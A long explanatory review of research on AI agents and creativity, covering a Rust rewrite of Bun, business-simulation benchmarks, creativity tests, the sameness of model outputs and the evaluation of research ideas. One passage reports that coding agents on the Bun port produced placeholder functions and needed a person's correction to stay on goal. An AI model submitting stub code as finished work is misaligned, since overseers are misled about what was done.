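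GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, so people were using the new code long before the project was finished. According to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), Toub drove the project while teammates connected the new code to other software and reviewed it. No one read all 800,000 lines. Pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines, so reviewers had to rely heavily on tests.

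Engineer's Codex argues that software rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program acts as a specification, although agents can miss undocumented behaviour. New software is harder because there may be no way to check in advance whether a feature should exist.

Agents have written large programs without an existing one to copy. OpenAI reports that three engineers directing its Codex agents produced about a million lines of code in five months, starting with no human-written code. They merged around 1,500 pull requests, roughly ten a day, so they had frequent opportunities to change direction. This was slower than the Bun rewrite, but the agents ran on older models, so the comparison doesn't show how much an existing program helps.

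### Notes, summaries and helper agents

Someone who only wants Bun in Rust has little reason to care whether the coherence came from the model, the scaffold or Sumner. People also rely on external aids, such as calendars and account books. The distinction becomes important on a new project, where nobody has yet prepared the guide, the tests or the list of things to fix.

In YC-Bench, use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success. This is weak evidence that notes cause success, because a stronger model may both write better notes and make better decisions. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but ended with less than a tenth as much money. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries that it never looked up again, but still had the best average score. Writing the summaries may have helped it think, but it didn't use them as memory.

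The team also tested whether agents would do better if they could see more of their own history. Three of the four models did best with 30 turns instead of the original 20, and GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled. The fourth, GPT-5.4, did best with 20. All four got worse when they saw more turns than their best number. Each setting had only three runs, but if lost text were the main problem, seeing more of it should have kept helping.

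An agent has to notice a lesson, record it, find it again and act on it. External notes can store the lesson, and a scratchpad that appears in every prompt also spares the agent from having to find it. Summaries help in the same way if they keep the details that later matter. None of these tools makes an agent follow its own rule, which Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 failed to do.

Helper agents can partly make up for a model's difficulty in holding to a goal. Bun's reviewers ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code, but they found serious faults the writers had missed. The model could evidently recognise those mistakes when a separate review prompted it to look for them. The rule against placeholder functions, however, came from Sumner. The port isn't proof that agents can hold to a goal for 11 days, because he corrected them when they didn't.

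Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving Sonnet 4.6 the scratchpad that Opus 4.6 had built up by the middle of the year and letting it run the same company from there. If Sonnet 4.6 then did as well as Opus 4.6, its weakness would be in noticing and recording lessons. If it kept accepting too many contracts, its weakness would be in acting on them.

A second experiment could have a reliable client turn adversarial in July. An agent that merely obeys its notes would keep working for that client, while a coherent one would notice the new failures and revise its notes. For software, someone could apply Sumner's final instructions to another large program and record every time a person had to step in.

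## What counts as creative and how it is tested

A program can check whether a plan reaches its goal, and a simulated shop ends the year with a known amount of money. Creativity has no comparable result to check, so claims about it depend heavily on how researchers define it and who scores it.

### Definitions

Most psychologists start from the "standard definition" of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012. It requires creative work to be both original and effective, where effective means that the work serves its purpose. A page of random letters doesn't qualify because it is useless, and neither does a photocopy of a good poem, which may still move readers but isn't original.

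The definition leaves open what the work has to differ from. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl has been creative, even though Shakespeare had the idea first. It is harder to tell whether an idea is new to a language model, because the model's training text almost certainly includes *Macbeth*, and outsiders usually can't search that text to see what else it contains.

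Boden also describes three ways of being creative. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a fresh metaphor does. The ideas need an intelligible link. In a metaphor that compares sleep to knitting, for example, the link is that both repair something.

Another way to be creative is to explore the possibilities within a style or a set of rules. A new chess opening is an example, since the rules always allowed it but nobody had tried it.

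The deepest kind of creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they couldn't think before. Euclid assumed that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one parallel to the line passes through the point. In the early nineteenth century János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently developed a geometry with more than one such parallel. In this geometry the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, which is impossible under Euclid's rules.

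The boundary between exploring within rules and changing them depends on which rules someone has in mind. A critic could say that Bolyai and Lobachevsky were exploring the larger space of all consistent sets of axioms. The claim that language models can explore within rules but never change them therefore can't be tested until someone specifies the rules.

The three examples also differ in how quickly people can tell whether the idea is good. A reader can judge a metaphor at once and a chess program can evaluate an opening in minutes, but non-Euclidean geometry became central to physics only with general relativity in 1915. A panel of raters judging it before then would probably have missed its value.

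### Product or process

The wind can carve a rock into a new and beautiful shape, but few people would call the wind creative. The standard definition has trouble with this case because it considers only the product. Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that a product is creative only if the right kind of process made it. They add that people who call something creative are also judging how it came about, even if they didn't see it being made. Some theorists go further and require intention, meaning the maker consciously pursues a goal. On their view, a language model without conscious goals can't be creative, however good its poems are.

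Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* that different definitions of creativity can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. A model's outputs may well count as creative if only the product matters, but may not if the process and the creator matter too. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden writes that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer.

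Experiments can still help with parts of the dispute. Blind ratings, in which the raters don't know who made what, provide evidence about the product. Searching older text for a model's phrases provides evidence about the process, because it can reveal copying. Testing whether a model can tell good work from bad also provides evidence about the process, since Boden thinks creative people both make links and evaluate them. None of these experiments can detect a conscious intention.

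### What the common tests measure

In the alternative uses task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford introduced, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Scorers count the ideas and rate how varied, rare and detailed they are. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* that the count means little for a language model, which can produce as many ideas as anyone wants. The task also doesn't require anyone to make an idea work. According to Tutone and colleagues, nobody has established that tests of this kind predict creativity, even in people.

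The divergent association task asks for a list of words that are as unrelated in meaning as possible. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the company the word keeps in a large body of text. The score is the average distance between the vectors:

score = average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of words

Here cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) is close to 1 for words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", and lower for "cat" and "algebra". The scoring is fast and needs no human judge. But the words don't have to serve any purpose, so a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well.

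Expert rating is closer to how people judge creative work outside the laboratory. Several experts score each piece independently, and the researchers average the scores. Unlike word distances, their ratings can reflect quality. But experts are slow and expensive, disagree with one another, and can recognise a borrowed idea only if they know the original.

The Creativity Index measures how much of a text already exists on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, begin by choosing a minimum length L. They then find the share of words in the text that don't belong to any matching run of L or more words in a collection of web pages. If this share is U(L), the index over the commonly used range of lengths is

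index = U(5) + U(6) + … + U(12)

Suppose a ten-word sentence contains one run of five words that appears online and no other matches. Half of its words are new at L = 5, so U(5) is 0.5. All ten are new at every greater length, so the index is 7.5 out of a possible 8.

"AI as Humanity's Salieri" (2024) measures creativity by how little of a text can be pieced together from snippets of existing web text. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference to its score. Preference tuning lowered models' scores by an average of 30.1%, perhaps because tuning pushes models towards phrasing that raters like.

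The index doesn't measure quality, so a string of random words would get a perfect score. An old plot in new words would also do well. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related measure by asking 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was novel and made sense both by itself and in context. Among the expressions with the rarest word sequences, about 91% of judgments were "not creative".

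That figure makes the measure look worse than it is, because the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, and even a perfect measure would have put many uncreative ones in a group that large. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average. The writers praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists entirely of common words. They rejected a very unusual line by GPT-5 about a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" because it didn't fit its context. The odds of producing a creative expression were roughly half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for published human writers, although each model contributed only five passages.

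The Creativity Index also works less well outside fiction. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, it averaged 0.76 for unconventional solutions to practical problems and 0.75 for conventional ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accepted and rejected research papers both averaged 0.71. Stories by people averaged 0.72 and stories by models 0.53, but the researchers had labelled all the human stories creative and all the model stories uncreative. The index may simply have distinguished human from machine writing, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues found it does better than specialised detectors.

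### Pickles, cacti and new products

*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, March 2026) compared people and models on Boden's first route, combining distant ideas. In the study, 140 adults and seven models suggested new features for ten everyday products. In one condition they had to borrow a property from a random source, for example to design a backpack inspired by a cactus. In the other they started from something users needed. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 rewrite all 2,800 ideas in the same short style so that differences in wording wouldn't affect the scores. About 1,000 people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5, and each idea received around ten ratings.

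| | Average originality with a random source |
|---|---|
| o3 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.02 |
| People | 2.93 |

Six of the seven models scored reliably higher than people, and Llama's small lead could have been due to chance. When everyone started from a user's need, people averaged 2.57 and all seven models scored higher. The random source therefore helped people but gave the models no overall benefit, though o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with it when the source was very different from the product.

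Raters tended to judge more original ideas to be less feasible, with a correlation of −0.74 between the two ratings. One person, told to use a pickle as inspiration, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The desk scored 4.78 for originality but 1.22 for usefulness, so it barely counts as creative under the standard definition.

However, raters also found the models' ideas more useful and more worth investing in, although less feasible, so strangeness doesn't explain the models' lead. With a random source, the most original tenth of people's ideas matched the models' top tenth on originality but scored 0.81 points lower on usefulness.

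The researchers suggest that people tended to copy how the source looked, while models copied how it worked. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, whereas a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. Only one researcher coded the 1,400 ideas for this difference, so a second person's coding would be a useful check.

The people in this study were ordinary adults recruited online, so the results don't show that models outperform product designers. o3 ranked first after rewriting all the ideas, including its own, which may have favored it, but the models ranked in the same order in a pilot without the rewriting. A more basic limit is that each rater saw about 30 ideas from many sources, so they would have had little chance to notice if one model kept proposing similar ideas, as language models often do.

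### Fiction in the style of other writers

Models did much worse in early tests of fiction writing. In 2023 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests, a classic set of creativity tests, to judge short stories. Professional writers' stories did substantially better than the models', according to a summary in *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026).

Two years later, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that extra training could reverse readers' preferences. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the passage's content. The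 team then trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author.

Readers compared a human passage with a model's passage without knowing which was which. The researchers published odds ratios, which correspond to these shares of comparisons won by the model:

| | Expert readers: quality | Expert readers: style | General readers: quality | General readers: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
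| Models with instructions only | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| GPT-4o trained on the author's books | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The experts came from the same group of 28 writers but never judged their own work. The 516 general readers had college degrees and slightly preferred the models' prose even before the extra training. These readers agreed very little with one another, so their average doesn't show how widely their tastes varied.

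Training on one author's books made the model's prose much harder to recognise as machine writing. A detector flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from the trained copies. Clichés had counted against the instruction-only passages among expert readers, but this effect almost disappeared after training. Much of what the experts disliked therefore seems to have come from the models' default style. The two rows aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the first covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors.

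Readers chose the better passage and the closer imitation, but they weren't asked which was more original. The instructions supplied the events, and the style came from an existing writer. In Boden's terms, the trained models explored a conceptual space that another writer had created. The experiment is good evidence that a model can write a short passage that experts like, but it didn't require the model to find a subject or develop its own voice.

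### When models do the judging

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to score creative work instead. Such a judge can be inconsistent. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* found that three runs of the same judge on the same item agreed only 40% of the time.

In August 2026, Tutone and colleagues compared automatic scores with 441 human ratings of 200 short stories. Users of a Reddit writing forum had written half of the stories, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the rest. Readers gave the two groups similar scores for novelty, 3.03 for people and 3.18 for models. The automatic judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave people 4.20 and models 4.90. It also gave every model story the maximum score of 5 for overall creativity, so that score can't be used to rank them.

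The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings. But each story received only about two ratings, and two readers can easily disagree. Even a good measure would correlate weakly with such a noisy average, so the index may track the opinion of a larger group better than 0.07 suggests. The judge gave model stories higher average scores on all 11 qualities, which noise is less likely to explain. It may have rewarded detail, since its creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores. Readers' creativity scores were more closely related to novelty, surprise and value.

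Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, got more encouraging results in July with short, practical ideas. Six models and three trained raters scored 1,103 ideas that people had written about workplace problems and saving water. The models' average scores correlated at 0.50 with the human scores, and individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. A company could reasonably use such a model to sort many suggestions, but it would lose some good ones if nobody read the rejects.

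How well models and people agree probably depends on both the material and which quality they are judging. Modarres and colleagues compared seven models' ratings of short Persian literary texts with human ratings and found average correlations of about 0.4 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness.

Models and people also respond differently to information about a product's reputation. Lyu and colleagues asked 1,195 people to rate products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some read an extra sentence about, for example, the product's brand or how fashionable it was. The sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average but barely changed the models' ratings.

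The models may have been right here. If creativity depends only on the product, a famous brand shouldn't make the product more creative, and the models were the better judges. Paul and Stokes could reply that creativity also depends on how someone made the product, but a brand name is poor evidence of that. Human ratings are therefore an imperfect standard for testing automatic ones.

### What a high originality score establishes

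One of o3's product ideas was a car with octopus-like suction pads that let it park on steep walls. If blind raters gave this idea a high score for originality, that would show it surprised them more than most of the other ideas they read. The score would be evidence of novelty, but only relative to what the raters already knew.

Someone would have to search patents and existing products to learn whether the idea was new in history, and an engineer would have to test whether the pads could hold a car. Evidence about how o3 arrived at the idea would require a different kind of experiment, such as checking its training data for similar designs. Mathematics is unusual because a program can check a proof and experts can search the literature for earlier ones. Most product ideas and stories that receive high originality scores have had neither check.

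## Why models give similar answers

Someone who rates one answer at a time can't tell whether a model keeps giving similar answers. An answer is novel if it differs from what already exists, while a set of answers to the same request is diverse if they differ from each other. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias may seem original to its first reader, but not to an editor who has received 500 like it.

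In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four small models from different developers write 20,000 stories in response to five versions of "Write a story". More than half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% contained the name Elias, which was about 900 times as common in the stories as in contemporary English novels. At least one word from a set of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Such short prompts leave a lot up to the model, but Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

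### Measuring diversity

Researchers usually convert each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents the whole text. They then measure diversity as the divergent association task does for single words, by taking the average distance between the vectors, or one minus their average cosine similarity. Diversity is zero when every answer is identical. This measure takes little computation, but embeddings also reflect topic, length and style, so two answers can be close together even when their ideas differ.

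The alternative is to label each answer with its main idea and count the ideas. A plain count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as one that appears 500 times, so researchers often calculate an effective number of ideas instead. If pₖ is the share of answers that express idea k,

effective number = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2. If one idea accounts for 90% of the answers and the other for 10%, the effective number is about 1.4. The weakness of this method is that a person or a model has to decide whether two answers express the same idea.

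A model's stories can become more similar in content even as their wording becomes more varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories by Olmo 3, an open model, before and after the training that follows next-token prediction. In one version of the model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity, which measures how much the stories differ in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

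### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known study of this problem is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 26,070 open-ended requests, such as for a motto or a product description, from real conversations with a chatbot. They chose 100 of these and had 25 models answer each one 50 times.

Models often gave similar answers when they received the same request more than once. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. People who switch to another company's model for a new idea may therefore get a similar one.

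The paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions, they saw a large cluster of river metaphors and a smaller cluster of weaver metaphors.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed this description. They labelled answers from 43 of the original models by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, alongside many other rare comparisons. In new answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. The description of two groups was wrong, but the answers were still very similar, since most in both sets compared time to a river.

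Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. To estimate this effect, the researchers compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. A revised version of the Hivemind paper describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

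The original study also didn't measure how varied people's answers would be. Time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, so people might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparing models with people

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) provides a human comparison for a similar task. In March 2026, 644 people each wrote four metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room, with instructions to avoid clichés. Some worked alone and others had help from a model. To deter secret use of AI, the survey ended the session of anyone working alone who switched windows twice.

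The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b the same tasks. For every participant, each model played a persona with that person's age, education, native language and political views. They measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of all the others about the same experience, so a higher score means less diversity.

Every set of model metaphors was more uniform than any human set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most varied of the three models, reached about 75% of the diversity of people working without AI. About half of the participants weren't native English speakers, and the models' metaphors were more varied when they wrote as some of these participants in the person's native language and then translated the answers. Claude's similarity score was still 0.528, higher than the 0.457 of the least diverse human group.

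This is good evidence that the sameness of the models' answers doesn't come from the task alone. It is weaker evidence about how similar their ideas are, because people also differ in style and sentence length, which embeddings pick up. The title's claim that models "cannot" simulate human diversity is too strong for a study of three models and one very short task. The personas also answered separately, and the researchers didn't ask a model for many different metaphors in one response, which is one of the more effective ways to get variety.

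### How preference tuning can narrow the range

One explanation is that the people who rate answers during preference tuning like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, show how even a mild taste of this kind would reduce diversity. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) the answer's true quality. If raters reward both quality and familiarity, the reward is

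r(y) = q(y) + α ln P(y)

where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Preference tuning looks for a new distribution P′ that earns high rewards without moving too far from the original, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is

P′(y) ∝ P(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting the reward into this formula gives

P′(y) ∝ P(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only P(y)^γ affects their relative probabilities. Any preference for familiar text makes γ greater than 1, which makes the most likely answers even more likely.

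Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the exponent γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two users hear the same joke rises from 38% to 50%, so users get less variety but no better jokes. With γ at 5, the first joke would make up 92% of the answers.

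To test whether raters prefer predictable answers, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a model without preference tuning gave it a higher probability. This fits the theory, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and raters may have been rewarding the more predictable answers for being clearer. The estimate also doesn't give a value for γ, because it uses the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

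Besides preference tuning, imitation training may also make a model's answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of Olmo 3 through their training. One first learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. It lost 62% of its original diversity in that stage and another 4 percentage points in preference tuning. A second version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% through imitation and another 23 points in preference tuning. The third, a group of models that went straight to reinforcement learning, kept 93%, although narrowing under reinforcement learning is a separate concern for harder problems.

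Raters' preference for familiar text can't explain why the first version lost diversity through imitation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research with the opposite result, in which imitation preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. Which stage reduces diversity probably depends on the data developers use.

Developers also want to remove some of the original variety, because much of it is bad answers. When Karouzos and colleagues asked for 16 stories per prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after training. But an automatic judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

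Elias the lighthouse keeper is hard to explain with the formula. A power above 1 favours answers that were already likely under the original model, but the name was rare in the web fiction in Olmo 3's training data, at about 4 uses per million words. The original model may still have given Elias a high probability after the words "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno found their 11 words in less than 4% of the stories used in Olmo 3's later training, though the share was higher in the preference data (8.0%) than in the examples for imitation (3.0%). Many of the other stories contained copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from such material and towards a few safe stories, but they haven't tested this.

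### Getting more variety from the same model

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a remedy that needs no extra training. The user asks for five jokes and their probabilities in one request, instead of asking for one joke five times. This produces more variety because the most likely list of five jokes contains five different ones, whereas the most likely answer to a request for one joke is the same every time.

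The researchers compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The automatic scores use embeddings and run from 0% to 100%. The human scores run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
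| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human score | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human score | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human score | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list provides most of the improvement on the automatic measure. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking a model to list every answer it could. But human raters noticed little extra variety in plain lists of poems and stories, so asking for probabilities may help more with longer creative work. Only 30 people rated each kind of writing.

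The method slightly lowered quality, especially with smaller models and longer lists. Asking the model to reason before it wrote the list mostly avoided this drop. However, quality was judged by a language model, and such judges are unreliable on creative writing.

Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. A temperature of T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them. A temperature of 2 would undo the squaring in the coffee example if the model chose between whole jokes, but it chooses one token at a time, and a high temperature makes nonsense more likely at every step. When Dong and Yakura raised the temperature, diversity levelled off below the human range. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 exceeded that level, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

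Changing the prompt is safer, though its effect on ideas is uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The answers' embeddings spread out considerably, and among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. No one checked whether the metaphors were good.

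These remedies help show whether training has removed a model's variety or only suppressed it. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked 100 times to name a US state, it said California 95 times and named only one other state. With the paper's method, it said California 5 times and named 20 states, all of which it already knew. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studies the same mismatch between what a model knows and what it outputs, and one of its prompts tells a model that it picked the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

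Prompting restores less of the variety in creative writing. The diversity score of Tulu 3, another open model, fell from 22.5% before its later training to 5.3% after preference tuning. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15%, two-thirds of the original score, so most of the variety was still in the model. The remaining third may be gone, or a better prompt might recover it.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem of similar answers on their own. Their main evidence is that turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore variety, which rules out only that one remedy. But even a perfect prompt for restoring variety would recover only the original model's range of answers, and these experiments don't show that this range is as wide as that of a large group of people.

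### When many people use the same model

A writer may not care that a chatbot gives other people similar ideas, but a publisher or a teacher would. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

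Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness, meaning suitability for publication, by 9.0%. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. Stories by people with access to AI were also more similar to each other, though the increase was modest, at about a tenth of the range among unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model but readers as a group get less variety.

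Dong and Yakura's experiment shows that the effect depends on what people ask the model to do. One group received five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. Another group had to think of their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain it. These are the similarity scores for the metaphors, where lower means more diverse:

| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
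|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

In one study, metaphors became more alike when GPT-4o suggested them and stayed about as varied when it didn't. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', but this difference was no longer detectable once everyone received suggestions. The change in the difference was small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't firmly establish that the suggestions reduced it.

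When the researchers measured each metaphor together with its explanation, responses from the group that had used AI only for explanations were also more similar to one another than those from people working alone. In both groups, the responses converged in the part GPT-4o had helped to write.

Both experiments involved very short English texts, and all the participants who had AI help used the same OpenAI model. People who use models from several companies might converge less, but "Artificial Hivemind" found similarities between models that suggest the benefit would be limited. A novelist who spends a year revising a model's suggestion also has many more chances to move away from it than someone writing eight sentences.

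## Choosing research questions and judging ideas

A research group usually has far more ideas than it can test, so it has to decide which ones deserve months of work. Researchers call skill at this "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Suppose a doctor suspects that a blood-pressure drug prevents migraines. Taste includes coming up with that idea, planning a trial that could prove it wrong, and noticing if the patients who improved had also started sleeping more. A person can be good at one of these skills and poor at the others.

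Choosing a research question takes both creativity and planning. A good question has to be new, but its value often becomes clear only after someone has done the work, so the researcher has to predict at the start how a long project will turn out. Raters can decide within a minute whether a car inspired by a pickle is original, but finding out whether a research idea works may take weeks of writing code and running experiments.

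### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

A Stanford team tested models' research ideas in two stages. In the first, in 2024, experts rated ideas on seven topics in natural language processing without being told which came from other experts and which from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the agent's ideas as significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up related material, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

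For the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Nineteen got an idea from a person and 24 got one from the agent. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from.

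These are the average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas before and after the work:

| | People's ideas: before | People's ideas: after | Agent's ideas: before | Agent's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The agent's ideas scored higher than people's on every measure beforehand and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than people's did, but the new ranking is less certain. None of the final differences was statistically significant when the team treated each idea as one data point. Most were significant when it treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the agent's lead disappeared, but not that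 people's ideas were better.

Poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups almost identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers who worked on the agent's ideas reported knowing their topics slightly better, although they spent an average of 94 hours on the work, compared with 113 for the other group.

The effectiveness score measured different things at the two stages, because reviewers first had to predict whether a method would work and later could see the results. That change alone doesn't explain the drop in the agent's score, since human ideas went through it too and kept theirs. The fall in the agent's novelty score is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what earlier researchers had already done. Some of the agent's early lead in novelty was probably a first impression that reviewers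 revised when they looked more closely.

The way the agent chose its ideas may have made this more likely. Suppose an idea's apparent quality is the sum of its real quality and a misleading appeal, which vary independently and by the same amount. If someone picks the best-looking ideas out of thousands, on average half of their apparent advantage will come from misleading appeal and will vanish once someone tries them. A person who writes down one idea after years in the field hasn't selected it from such a large pool.

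The experts who rated the proposals weren't good at predicting which ideas would turn out well either. For most measures, Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out. Among the agent's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward, though 24 ideas are too few to support a firm conclusion. Ratings of untested proposals are therefore a poor way to measure research taste, whoever wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also predates reasoning models, so its results are weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are.

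### Writing good proposals and picking the best one

Hiring 43 researchers for 100 hours each is expensive, but agents can now run small experiments, which makes it practical to test every idea a model proposes, including those it ranks lowest. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six frontier models seven recent papers on natural language processing and asked them to propose minimum viable experiments, the smallest tests worth running. Each model also ranked its proposals and forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold it had set itself. A separate agent attempted all the experiments, and three other models audited the results.

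The auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposed experiments (47%) to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 (18% of the total) also went beyond the original paper and weren't obvious, though that is still a lot of usable proposals from seven papers.

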